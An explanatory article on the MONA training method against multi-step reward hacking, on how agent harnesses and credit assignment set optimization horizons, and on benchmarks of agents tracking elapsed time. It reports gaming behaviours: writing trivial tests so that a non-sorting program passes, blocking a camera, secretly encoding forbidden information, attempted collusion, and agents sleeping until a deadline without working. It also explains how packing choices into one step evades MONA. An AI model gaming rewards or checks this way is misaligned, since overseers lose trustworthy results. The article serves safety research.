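Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a training method from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) present it in *MONA* as a defence against multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, such as weakening a test and then exploiting the weakness.

Where ordinary reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, MONA sets γ to 0 and adds an overseer's approval. In state s_i, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

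r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Under MONA, the agent would earn reward for submitting plan B's job because the overseer expected retraining to help, whether or not the new filter later worked.

A longer version also counts the rewards of the next M steps. The agent then maximizes the expected value of

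Σ γ^(j−i) r^I(s_j, a_j) + r^A(s_(i+M+1), a_(i+M+1))

with the sum running from j = i to j = i + M. A discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, whereas this window gives rewards beyond its edge no direct weight at all. They can still have an indirect effect, because the agent's choices later in the window come from training that looks past the window. Farquhar and colleagues consider this effect hard to predict but probably milder than that of ordinary training.

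The main theorem in the MONA paper concerns control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could get more reward by controlling it. In a causal diagram, this requires a path from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward used in training. Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later state to every later reward. Under MONA, they reach only the state and rewards of the current step, so the agent has no incentive to prepare a hack for later. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

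MONA does not have to make an agent less capable. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it finds an optimal policy if the approval matches the true value of acting optimally from then on. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from each state, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

### Coding and camera experiments

In the coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, and a fixed copy of the model graded whether each was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. It then wrote the program, and its reward was mainly the share of its own tests that the program passed. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the reward for the program influence how the model wrote its tests.

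After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, whereas the MONA agent wrote a program that sorts. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on hidden tests. Both kinds of agent had tried this cheat during training.

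Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers created an artificial starting point by telling it to act as a "bad programmer", which left room for improvement. In early versions of the task, the model hardly ever tried to hack, and both methods produced safe behaviour.

The other main experiment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer horizons. An agent on a 4×4 grid was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It received a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 per step, with a limit of 50 steps. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box falling in, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. The researchers based the approval on how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each state, and in some runs they added random noise.

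With a horizon of one step, the agent didn't learn to block the camera. Longer horizons made the hack more common. When approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. In a version where blocking the camera could take up to three boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. MONA also stopped the hacking in an agent that had already learned it, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

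In a third experiment, on loan applications, a language model learned under ordinary training, but not under MONA, to pass itself forbidden information in disguised form. A later version of the paper adds an inconclusive auction experiment, in which agents under ordinary training tried various ways of colluding but never settled on one.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the neural-network version of the camera experiment against the published result files, without repeating the full training. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The best of these runs also had no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These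 were mostly single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

### Approval before or after the wait

MONA's protection depends on when and how the overseer decides whether to approve an action. Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of doing this by safety. The safest is for overseers to predict whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. It is less safe to let an AI finish the task in a simulator and base approval on the result. The least safe is to watch the real outcome and reward the earlier action accordingly, which amounts to ordinary training. In one test, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and multi-step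 reward hacking returned.

For plan B, the overseer therefore has to judge the submission at hour 0. If approval depends on whether the filter works, the optimization horizon extends to hour 48, even when the training code sets it to one step.

### A step that lasts two days

A MONA step ends when the agent receives either a reward or a response from its environment that it could act on. The definition doesn't mention duration, so MONA's horizon depends on the harness, like any other horizon counted in steps. Suppose the reward for plan B is the new filter's score, which arrives with the job's result:

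| How the agent runs the 48-hour job | Steps | Does a one-step horizon link the score to the submission? |
|---|---|---|
| One blocking call that runs the job and returns the score | 1 | Yes |
| One call to submit the job, one that blocks until the score arrives | 2 | No |
| Submit, sleep, read the score | 3 | No |
| Submit, check 48 times, read the score | 50 | No |

With Claude Code's default time limit, the case in the first row usually becomes one of the other cases, because the agent gets a response when the harness moves the command to the background. If the limit were raised to two days, the result would again fall within the one-step horizon.

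Whether MONA prevents a hack could depend on whether the agent submits a job and reads its score in one call or two. Suppose the agent also picks the emails used to score the new filter, and could pick easy ones. If it submits the job in one call and reads the score in another, the score can't reward the choice of easy emails, just as the program's score couldn't reward easy tests under MONA in the coding experiment. If one blocking call does everything, the choice and the score fall in the same step, so even one-step training rewards the hack, and only an overseer who noticed the easy emails could counteract it. The coding experiment would have had the same weakness if the agent had handed in its tests and program in a single message.

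A script can also pack many decisions into one step. An agent could write a loop that retrains the filter with different emails until the score passes 95%. The script would react to each result, but the agent would see nothing until the loop ended. By contrast, a monitoring tool ends a step each time it passes the agent a line of output, so a one-step horizon reaches only to the next line.

Farquhar and colleagues write that most environments have a natural step, such as one turn of dialogue or one web request. They advise developers to keep each step small enough for overseers to evaluate accurately and, by a safe margin, too small for an agent to do unacceptable harm. This limit could be severe for highly capable agents, though Farquhar and colleagues don't know how severe.

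Under this advice, whether a step is acceptable depends on what it can do rather than how long it takes. A two-day call that only waits may be acceptable, while a one-second call that starts a script with access to the user's mailbox may not be. For long jobs, the advice favours tools that return as soon as the job starts. The overseer can then judge the submission separately, and the job's result can't influence how training treats the submission.

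### Why MONA offers no guarantee

Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that MONA rules out reward hacking. It doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the coding experiment, for instance, the agent could have written a program that listed the expected answer to each test. A model may also pursue multi-step hacks because of other parts of its training.

An agent can also set up a hack by accident if the first step earns reward for some other reason. For example, an overseer might approve of an agent saving the user's mail password in its notes because the agent will need it to install the filter when it wakes up. Misusing the password then takes only one more step. Farquhar and colleagues expect such accidents to be much less dangerous than deliberate optimization, but since they can happen, no simple proof can rule out all long hacks.

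An agent with a longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward. In one small constructed decision problem, an agent with a one-step horizon ends with a total reward of 91, while an agent with a two-step horizon ends with −91. The second agent chooses a path that looks better over two steps but turns out badly on the third.

A drawback of MONA is that it gives the agent no incentive to learn an excellent strategy if no overseer can see why it is excellent. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring rather than MONA for the systems of the time, and presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems.

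### Cooperation with γ set to zero

Even with a discount factor of 0, some algorithms train agents to give up reward now for reward later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward at each step is:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
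|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. If the discount factor γ is 0, the agent should defect, because only the current reward counts. Carlsmith's choice between 1 today and 10 for tomorrow's agent has the same structure with larger rewards.

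Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, almost always did, because defecting earns more whatever the previous move was.

Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, was less reliable. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It couldn't see its previous move, so its estimates averaged the rewards in both rows of the table. It also tended to repeat that move, so it mostly got −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. This could make its estimate for cooperating about as high as its estimate for defecting.

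Population-based training also produced cooperation. It trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. If it compares agents on rewards earned after several steps of training, agents that cooperated earlier have an advantage. Cooperation appeared even when the comparison came after every step, probably because an agent that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated just before. Cooperation was more common in larger populations and with more frequent replacement.

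Krueger and colleagues reduced the effect by rotating the agents through copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one agent's cooperation went to the next agent. This brought cooperation close to zero in most cases, but cooperation remained as high as 20% with ten agents and a comparison after every step. The method didn't work well in their simulation of a news recommender. Their dilemma is far simpler than anything an LLM agent does, since a single number determines the whole policy, but it shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't by itself make training myopic.

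The interval between comparisons can also be set in calendar time. In *Non-myopia stories*, every 50 days an outer process replaces the worst 50 of 100 stamp-collecting models with copies of the best 50. If these models could sleep, the process would still select for results up to 50 days away, however few steps the models took. Developers could apply the rotation to plan B by having each run wake up to a job that another run had submitted.

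### Why predicting one token isn't a one-token horizon

*IID vs Myopia* calls next-token prediction myopic because the goal is to predict each item accurately rather than to be as accurate as possible overall. The text is fixed in advance, so a model can't make token 200 easier to predict by changing its prediction at token 10. Training therefore doesn't reward it for steering the text.

But, as Carlsmith noted, training does reward preparation for later tokens. The error on token 200 is −log p(x_200 | x_1, …, x_199), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The network calculates p using results it computed while reading the earlier tokens. An update that reduces this error can therefore change what the model computes at token 10, even if the change doesn't help it predict token 11.

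Farquhar and colleagues note that models trained this way can write coherent paragraphs. This is only indirect evidence that the models prepare ahead, since a model might also stay coherent by fitting each word to the text so far. Still, a model that prepared just 600 tokens ahead would cover all of plan B, including the two days in the middle.

### Credit by token, turn or trajectory

After learning to predict text, LLM agents usually go through reinforcement learning. The training process has to decide which parts of a run deserve credit for the result, and the simplest choice is to credit all of them. The widely used method GRPO scores each of several attempts by comparing its reward with the others'. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) points out that such scores summarize a whole run without identifying which event changed the outcome.

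Credit assignment is a serious problem in long runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the topic, cites a coding setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. If the agent makes one bad tool call on the third turn and the run fails, dozens of good later calls receive the same penalty as the bad one.

Some newer methods assign credit to smaller units. GiGPO, for example, finds situations that recur across attempts and compares the actions that followed. Polling could create many such situations, since an agent that reads "still running" for the tenth time is in nearly the same position as it was the ninth time. Other methods give a reward after each turn. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) argues that even assigning credit by step is too coarse, because it treats reasoning tokens the same as action tokens.

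*VETTA* (2026) combines credit for turns and tokens. In its example, an agent in a simulated house has to look at a book under a desk lamp, which takes three turns, with credits of 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875. The method adjusts the credit of each token within a turn, and the adjustments average zero over the whole response. In the last turn, "desklamp" gains 0.421, for a total of 2.296, and in the second turn, "from" loses 0.695. Token-level credit could matter a great deal for waiting, because a single token can determine whether an agent sleeps for two hours or two days.

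If every part of a run shares the final reward without discounting, the optimization horizon covers the whole run, however long it lasts. With discounting, it would matter a lot whether the discount applies per turn or per token. In a run of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, a factor of 0.99 per turn would leave the first turn with about 53% of the final reward, while a factor of 0.9999 per token would leave the first token with about 0.0002%.

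LLM agents have no standard discount factor. Farquhar and colleagues withheld details of their Gemini training as proprietary. Published examples often don't discount rewards. According to Heath, the released code for the camera experiment sets the discount factor, γ, to 1 and limits the horizon by cutting runs into short episodes. The camera agent isn't a language model, but Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) also use an undiscounted sum of rewards for a language model agent in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*.

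### Training that favours quick actions

How long an action takes can affect what an agent learns even if the reward doesn't depend on it. To save time, many training systems are asynchronous: many workers run the agent in parallel, and the model learns from each result as it arrives. Yang and colleagues found that this favours quick actions. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write programs for Kaggle machine-learning competitions. In one task, its programs became much faster as training progressed, until the model settled on a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs scored higher.

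Yang and colleagues attribute the agent's preference for fast solutions to slow actions contributing fewer updates. They reason that in a fixed training period T, an action x yields about π(x)T/Δt_x results, where π(x) is the probability of choosing the action and Δt_x is its duration. Slow actions are also more likely to hit a time limit. To compensate, Yang and colleagues multiply each update by the action's duration divided by the average duration in the batch. They report that the agent then stopped favouring fast solutions. Together with partial credit for unfinished programs, this change made the small model better on average across 12 tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without such training.

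For plans A and B, the formula predicts 288 results from plan A (patching the filter by hand in ten minutes) for each one from plan B, if the agent is equally likely to choose either. But that ratio depends on the workers dividing their time equally between the plans. If each worker instead chooses again whenever it finishes, both plans produce equally many results in the long run, and the bias comes from plan A's results arriving earlier. With 100 workers, the model would receive about 100 results from plan A before the first result from plan B arrived at hour 48. By then, training might already have taught it to avoid plan B. Weighting results by duration would overcorrect in the long run, because both plans' results would be equally common but each one from plan B would count 288 times as much.

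Weighting of this kind changes how strongly the model learns from slow actions, but it doesn't make time a cost. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, do make it one. They note that reinforcement learning for language models usually assumes that every action costs the same, and they use semi-Markov theory to maximize reward per unit of time instead. Training replaces each reward r with

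r − ρδ

where δ is the action's duration and ρ is an estimate, based on past attempts, of how much reward the agent could earn per unit of time.

They tested this on a slightly larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, with 22 machine-learning tasks. Within the same time budget, the new method scored 19.2% better on average than ordinary training, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. In one example, the ordinary agent's program took 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727, while the new agent's took 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469. The tasks favor speed by design, since a fixed time budget allows more attempts when each one is short.

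Penalizing run time created a new way to cheat. A program that crashes on its first line gets no reward but uses almost no time, so it can score higher than an honest attempt that runs for a long time. Tian and Yang therefore penalize every failed program as if it had run for the full time limit, and subtract another 10 from its reward.

This reward would heavily penalize plan B. With ρ at 360 per hour, the rate for repeating plan A indefinitely, plan A would be worth 60 − 60 = 0, and plan B would be worth 100 − 17,280 = −17,180. That penalty makes sense if the agent can do nothing else during those 48 hours. If it can work on other tasks while the job runs, it gives up much less reward by waiting than the formula subtracts.

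The harness also affects how much time counts against a plan. If the job runs in the background, the call that submits it returns within seconds, and the 48 hours count only if the harness also times the sleep. A harness that timed only commands and ignored the gap between two runs would count only a few seconds of work against plan B, and training would then favour plan B over plan A.

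## Controlled tests of whether agents can track time and wait well

An agent can plan in hours, or discount by the hour, only if it can tell how many hours have passed. A language model has no clock of its own. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), it instead has knowledge from its training text of how long tasks take people, and the current time if someone puts it in the prompt. The model can't observe its own speed. Writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 20 seconds on a consumer chip and 8 seconds through an online service, and the text looks the same in all three cases.

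Most experiments on agents and time involve seconds or minutes. None focuses on a two-day wait, so applying their results to plan B (retraining the spam filter with a 48-hour job) means extrapolating.

### Working for a requested time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents on three skills: working for a requested length of time, forecasting how long a task will take, and estimating afterwards how long it took. It used 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, programming, computer use and AI research. The agents were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code.

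In the test of requested times, each agent did each task in three fresh sessions, each with a different requested working time. These times ranged from one minute to 60 hours, and a task's longest was typically 16 times its shortest. The prompt asked the agent to work for the full period and do the task as well as it could. The agent could check the time and choose when to stop, but a hidden cutoff would stop it at twice the task's longest requested time.

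| Agent | Within 5% of the requested time | Too early | Too late | Typical error | Increase in runtime when the request is 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18× | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86× | 1.9× |

The typical error is the factor by which the runtime missed the request, so an agent that always took half or double the requested time would score 2×. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on short requests. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. It did better on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimization problem, it ran for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes.

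An agent can finish on time without working the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks other than pure question answering. In 11 the agent was still working near the end, in 24 it was re-checking earlier work, and in 14 it had gone to sleep after appearing to finish. Sol slept in 3 of 13 such runs, while Fable kept working throughout all 4 of its runs. Asking an agent to work for the longest time produced a better score than asking for the shortest on only about a quarter of the tasks.

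An agent that sleeps until the deadline ignores the instruction to work, but plan B requires the same skill, which takes only a clock and a sleep command. The test therefore measures how well an agent controls its wall-clock running time, not how deeply it plans. There is also little evidence for long periods, because only four tasks had requests above 8.3 hours. Each agent did each task once per requested time, and all the requests used the same wording.

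### Predicting and remembering runtimes

To choose between plans based on time, an agent also has to predict how long each will take. Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, then timed them doing the tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The estimates from two small open models did not correlate significantly with the real durations.

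Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 of the pairs, the task labelled harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only two of those pairs. This suggests that it judged duration by difficulty, though 11 pairs is a small sample. On six longer tasks with tools, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. When asked afterwards how long its runs had taken, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for runs that took ten minutes.

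The newer agents in AgentTime made smaller errors. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol. Most forecasts were too high, but they rose roughly in proportion to the real runtimes. In a preliminary study on different tasks, two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, predicted about an hour and a half for nearly every task, although GPT-5.5 needed 17.5 minutes on average.

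Astra's typical error was 2.9× when it forecast a runtime and 1.18× when it had to match one, so an agent can keep to a schedule even if it can't plan one accurately. Forecasting errors of this size could change which plan it chooses. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, plan B is worth 61.7 and plan A (patching the filter by hand) is worth 59.9. An agent that expected both plans to take three times as long would value plan B at 23.5 and plan A at 59.7, so it would choose plan A.

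Agents estimate the length of a finished run more accurately when they have time cues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long its run had taken on 23 tasks, and removed information in stages. With a tool that reported elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. They were still good when the agent had only its transcript, which contained file dates, the durations of test runs and similar cues. When the researchers removed these cues and the model's encrypted reasoning, Sol's typical error rose from 1.07× to 5.38×. Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6×, which was 1.9 and 2.5 times their earlier errors, respectively. Short science questions caused most of the error for Sol and Astra. Without them, the errors were 2.0× for Fable, 1.7× for Sol and 1.4× for Astra.

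### Tokens as a substitute for a clock

An agent without time cues can still see how much text there is. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, proposed that models can convert numbers of tokens into time. They tested this by having models judge how long dialogues lasted, respond to users who said they were in a hurry, and play a game under time pressure. They concluded that models have some awareness of passing time, which varies with model size and reasoning ability. But longer dialogues usually contain more text, so a model can judge their duration well from the amount of text alone.

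Counting transcript events works as a way to estimate elapsed time when an agent keeps a steady pace. In a preliminary AgentTime study of 200 runs per harness, the number of events in a transcript correlated with runtime at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own estimates correlated slightly less, at 0.86 and 0.48.

An agent that sleeps for a long time can't tell how much time has passed from the amount of text it has written. Fable writes about 80 tokens per second, so an agent that converted tokens into time at that rate would estimate 7.5 seconds for plan B's 600 tokens. Plan B actually takes 48 hours, about 23,000 times longer. The same method gives 100 seconds for plan A, which takes ten minutes, so that estimate is off by only a factor of six. To avoid the much larger error on plan B, the agent would need a tool or the harness to supply the date when it woke up.

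### Recognizing stale information

After a sleep, an agent also has to decide which of its earlier observations still hold. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built the TicToc dataset to test this. It contains 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, from stock prices, which change within seconds, to facts about planets. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. Each has three versions with different gaps before the last question, from a few seconds to several months depending on the scenario. At least five people judged whether the agent should make a new call, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict.

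The score averages how often a model called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't, so guessing gives 50%. The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with timestamps on every message. Telling the models directly how much time had passed added at most a few points for a few of them. Timestamps made most models call tools more often, including when the old result was still good.

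The models called tools more often in long conversations, with or without timestamps. To separate conversation length from elapsed time, Cheng and colleagues looked separately at conversations with a final gap of about three minutes and those with a final gap of about three days. The pattern held in both groups, so the models seem to use the number of turns as a sign that information is old. This rule would fail in plan B, where the agent checks the user's mail settings, sleeps for 48 hours and wakes up. Only a couple of turns have passed, so it would probably treat the settings as fresh.

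Fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts from six Qwen3 models contained a timestamp, which gives a clue to the cause. A general reminder in the prompt to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped advanced reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, but not most of the others. Training worked much better than prompting. Cheng and colleagues trained five small models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and all five improved greatly on scenarios they hadn't seen.

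TicToc measures agreement with people's opinions about one decision at the end of a scripted conversation. It doesn't show whether an agent that chose the wait itself and knew why would make the same mistakes. The tested models are also older than those in AgentTime.

### Choosing how long to sleep

She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, tested waiting itself. An agent had just started one of three simulated jobs on a computer cluster, which took 35, 45 or 55 seconds on average. It could sleep for any length of time and then check the job, which reported only "pending" or "done". Over 12 rounds, it received a summary of the previous round with the job, the number of checks and the total time. The score, which should be as low as possible, is

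N × exp((T_confirm − T_true) / T_true)

where N is the number of checks, T_true is when the job finished and T_confirm is when the agent found out. A single check at the exact moment of completion scores 1.

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long, cautious sleeps and shortened them over the rounds. GPT-5.1 chose good lengths from the start, which suggests it could estimate the durations from the commands. Qwen3-next-80B slept for 60 seconds every time and still got competitive scores. A 60-second sleep scores about 2.0 under the formula on a 35-second job and 1.1 on a 55-second job.

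Qwen's result shows that the jobs were similar enough in length for one fixed sleep to suit them all, so the test can't tell us whether an agent would choose minutes for one job and days for another. The other models' improvement is also weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because the prompt told them to start with a cautious delay and gradually reduce it. She and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that the models sometimes reasoned for so long that the job finished before they needed to sleep.

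The formula reflects a judgement about how bad an extra check is compared with a delay. A second check doubles the score, and so does learning the result late by 69% of the job's duration, which is 31 seconds for a 45-second job and 33 hours for plan B's job. If the agent checked plan B's job every hour, it would make 48 checks and score 48, which is worse than checking once and learning the result a week late. This scoring would suit an agent whose checks were expensive or risky, but not a user who wanted a working filter soon.

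### Using the wait for other work

An agent with several tasks can work on one while it waits for another. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robotouille*, a simulated kitchen with synchronous tasks and asynchronous ones, in which the agent has to plan around delays such as cooking times. An agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 47% of the synchronous tasks but only 11% of the asynchronous ones. The result is at least two model generations old, so the gap between the scores matters more than the scores themselves. The delays may not explain the whole gap, since the asynchronous tasks also require the agent to keep track of more things at once.

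Shi and colleagues gave agents 712 combinations of two or three unrelated tasks with delayed tool results. Each task required tool calls in a fixed order, and a later call often needed the result of an earlier one. An agent succeeded only if it completed every task in the combination. The best of 19 models, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, succeeded on 38% of the combinations. It completed about half of the pairs but only 27% to 37% of the groups of three.

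Longer delays made the tasks harder for most models. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 35% when results arrived after zero or one turn (chosen at random) to 29% after one or two turns and 26% after two. Weaker models often made the next call in a task before the previous result had arrived, and sometimes invented the missing values. Others forgot a task or used a tool from the wrong task. Some small models switched between tasks often and still scored badly.

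These results tell us a limited amount about waiting because the benchmark measures delay in turns, so an agent can get the result sooner by making more calls. In plan B, the job takes 48 hours however many calls the agent makes. The benchmark tests whether an agent remembers what it is waiting for and which work depends on it, but not whether it can judge how long to wait before checking back.

### Choices between earlier and later rewards

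Other experiments ask models whether they would rather have a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. In 2024, *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that all the models it tested discounted future money more steeply than people do. Its authors fitted the models' answers to a hyperbolic curve,

U = x / (1 + kd)

where x is the amount of money, d is the delay and k is the discount rate. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o's choices also fitted a hyperbolic curve closely, though its authors left models without a consistent curve out of the main analysis.

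Newer models can be more patient than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports values of k below 0.005 for language models on a standard psychological questionnaire, compared with about 0.013 for people. The questionnaire gives delays in days, so k is a daily rate. If an agent discounted the spam filter's value at 0.005 per day, plan B would be worth 99.0, far more than plan A. The agent would prefer plan A only if k were above about 0.34, more than 60 times as high.

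These rates depend heavily on how researchers ask. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had the models reason before answering, a small model became more impatient and a larger one more patient. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between money today and up to $85 later. Most, including several reasoning models, didn't show the pattern expected of people, who become more willing to wait as the delay shrinks or the premium grows. Models may be improving, though. *EconEvals* (2025) found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose more consistently than Claude 3.5 Sonnet between $100 now and a larger sum in a year, and accepted a lower interest rate.

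A model can also state a preference that conflicts with its own goal. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Their main test model, the small Qwen3-4B, chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Only advanced models, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose the smaller sum in 95% to 100% of cases. Some of the smaller Claude models did so by using a simple rule that failed for longer deadlines.

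Two 2026 papers test behaviour more directly by adapting the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent decides at every step whether to take the small reward or keep waiting. The experiments vary its persona, its exposure to other agents and whether it questions itself. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses a similar set-up with simulated minutes. Both analyse how long agents wait. An agent that can sleep through the delay would face the choice only once, but in these experiments each unit of delay brings another decision. The design therefore can't separate impatience with the length of the wait from a tendency to give in after being asked many times.

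So stated choices are weak evidence about what an agent would do with a real job. The payments are imaginary, and waiting for them requires nothing of the model. A model's answers about money also may not predict how it uses tools, just as Astra forecast poorly but still kept to a requested time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave agents that act over many turns to future work. A direct test would offer an agent real versions of plans A and B, vary the hours and the number of calls separately, and compare its choices with its questionnaire answers.

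### What the harness supplies and what the model does with it

AgentTime tests whether the model or the harness caused the difference between Astra, which ran in Codex, and Fable, which ran in Claude Code. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each model in the other harness on 34 tasks, with requested runtimes of up to 80 minutes. They measured how closely runtime followed the request with a slope, which is 1 if runtime grows in proportion to the request and 0 if it doesn't change.

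| Model | On time in Claude Code | On time in Codex | Slope in Claude Code | Slope in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 61% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Fable 5.1 | 5% | 1% | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Changing the model moved the slope by about 0.7, and changing the harness moved it by about 0.15. The harness had a larger effect on how many of Astra's runs landed within 5% of the request, but part of this may come from the outside service that carried the swapped runs. Astra's median step took 25 seconds on that service, which is long enough to matter for a 75-second request.

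Both harnesses let the model read a clock, so the swap compares how two models used similar information. Fable often didn't check the clock until late. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question in Codex, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock for the first time, started counting from then and answered after 15 minutes. An agent that has to request the time can't check it while it is writing.

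*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that shows more clearly what happens without a clock. The researchers trained a small model to choose actions based on elapsed time, for example by judging whether a background job should have finished or a stored result had expired. When they fed the number of elapsed seconds directly into the model's internal calculations instead of the prompt, it chose correctly in 93% of cases. Accuracy was 55% without the time. It fell to 33% when the researchers shuffled times between cases, mostly because the model acted on the wrong time. Writing the time into the prompt, with similar training, gave 99%. The researchers don't claim that the model tracks time by itself, and they recommend ordinary code for simple checks such as whether a deadline has passed.

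The harness can also greatly affect how well an agent acts in a changing environment. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models in several harnesses on tasks that included a simulated home, where the agent has to choose and time its actions as conditions change. Opus 5 scored 94% in Claude Code but 45% in Factory Droid, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 95% in Codex to 61% in Factory Droid. These scores also depend on how well the agent reads and controls the devices, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from timing.

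These results suggest that an agent gets the time from its harness and tools, but how well it uses the time depends mainly on the model and its training. Neither can replace the other. Timestamps did little for most models in TicToc until researchers trained them to respond to elapsed time, and ChronoState's trained model did badly when it received no time or the wrong one. For plan B, a harness could remove much of the difficulty by waking the agent when the job ends and telling it how long it slept. The agent would then not have to guess how long to sleep or search old files for dates.

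None of these experiments tests what this means for discounting. If training made a model prefer rewards that come in fewer hours, and the harness then hid the clock, the agent would have to discount by something it could count, such as calls or tokens. With the discount factors used earlier for the two plans, that could make it switch from plan A to plan B, even though neither its training nor the plans had changed.

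## Benchmarks: what "long-horizon" means in tests of ability and risk

Researchers call many agent benchmarks "long-horizon", but the benchmarks measure length in at least four units: hours of human work, days on a simulated calendar, tokens, and planned tool calls. A long horizon in one unit is weak evidence of a long horizon in another. The difference between units matters most when people use scores to judge how dangerous an agent could be.

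### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The researchers first timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, took seconds, and the longest took about 30 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

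Agents then attempted each task about eight times, and each run counted as a success or a failure. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the probability of success p from the task's length t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

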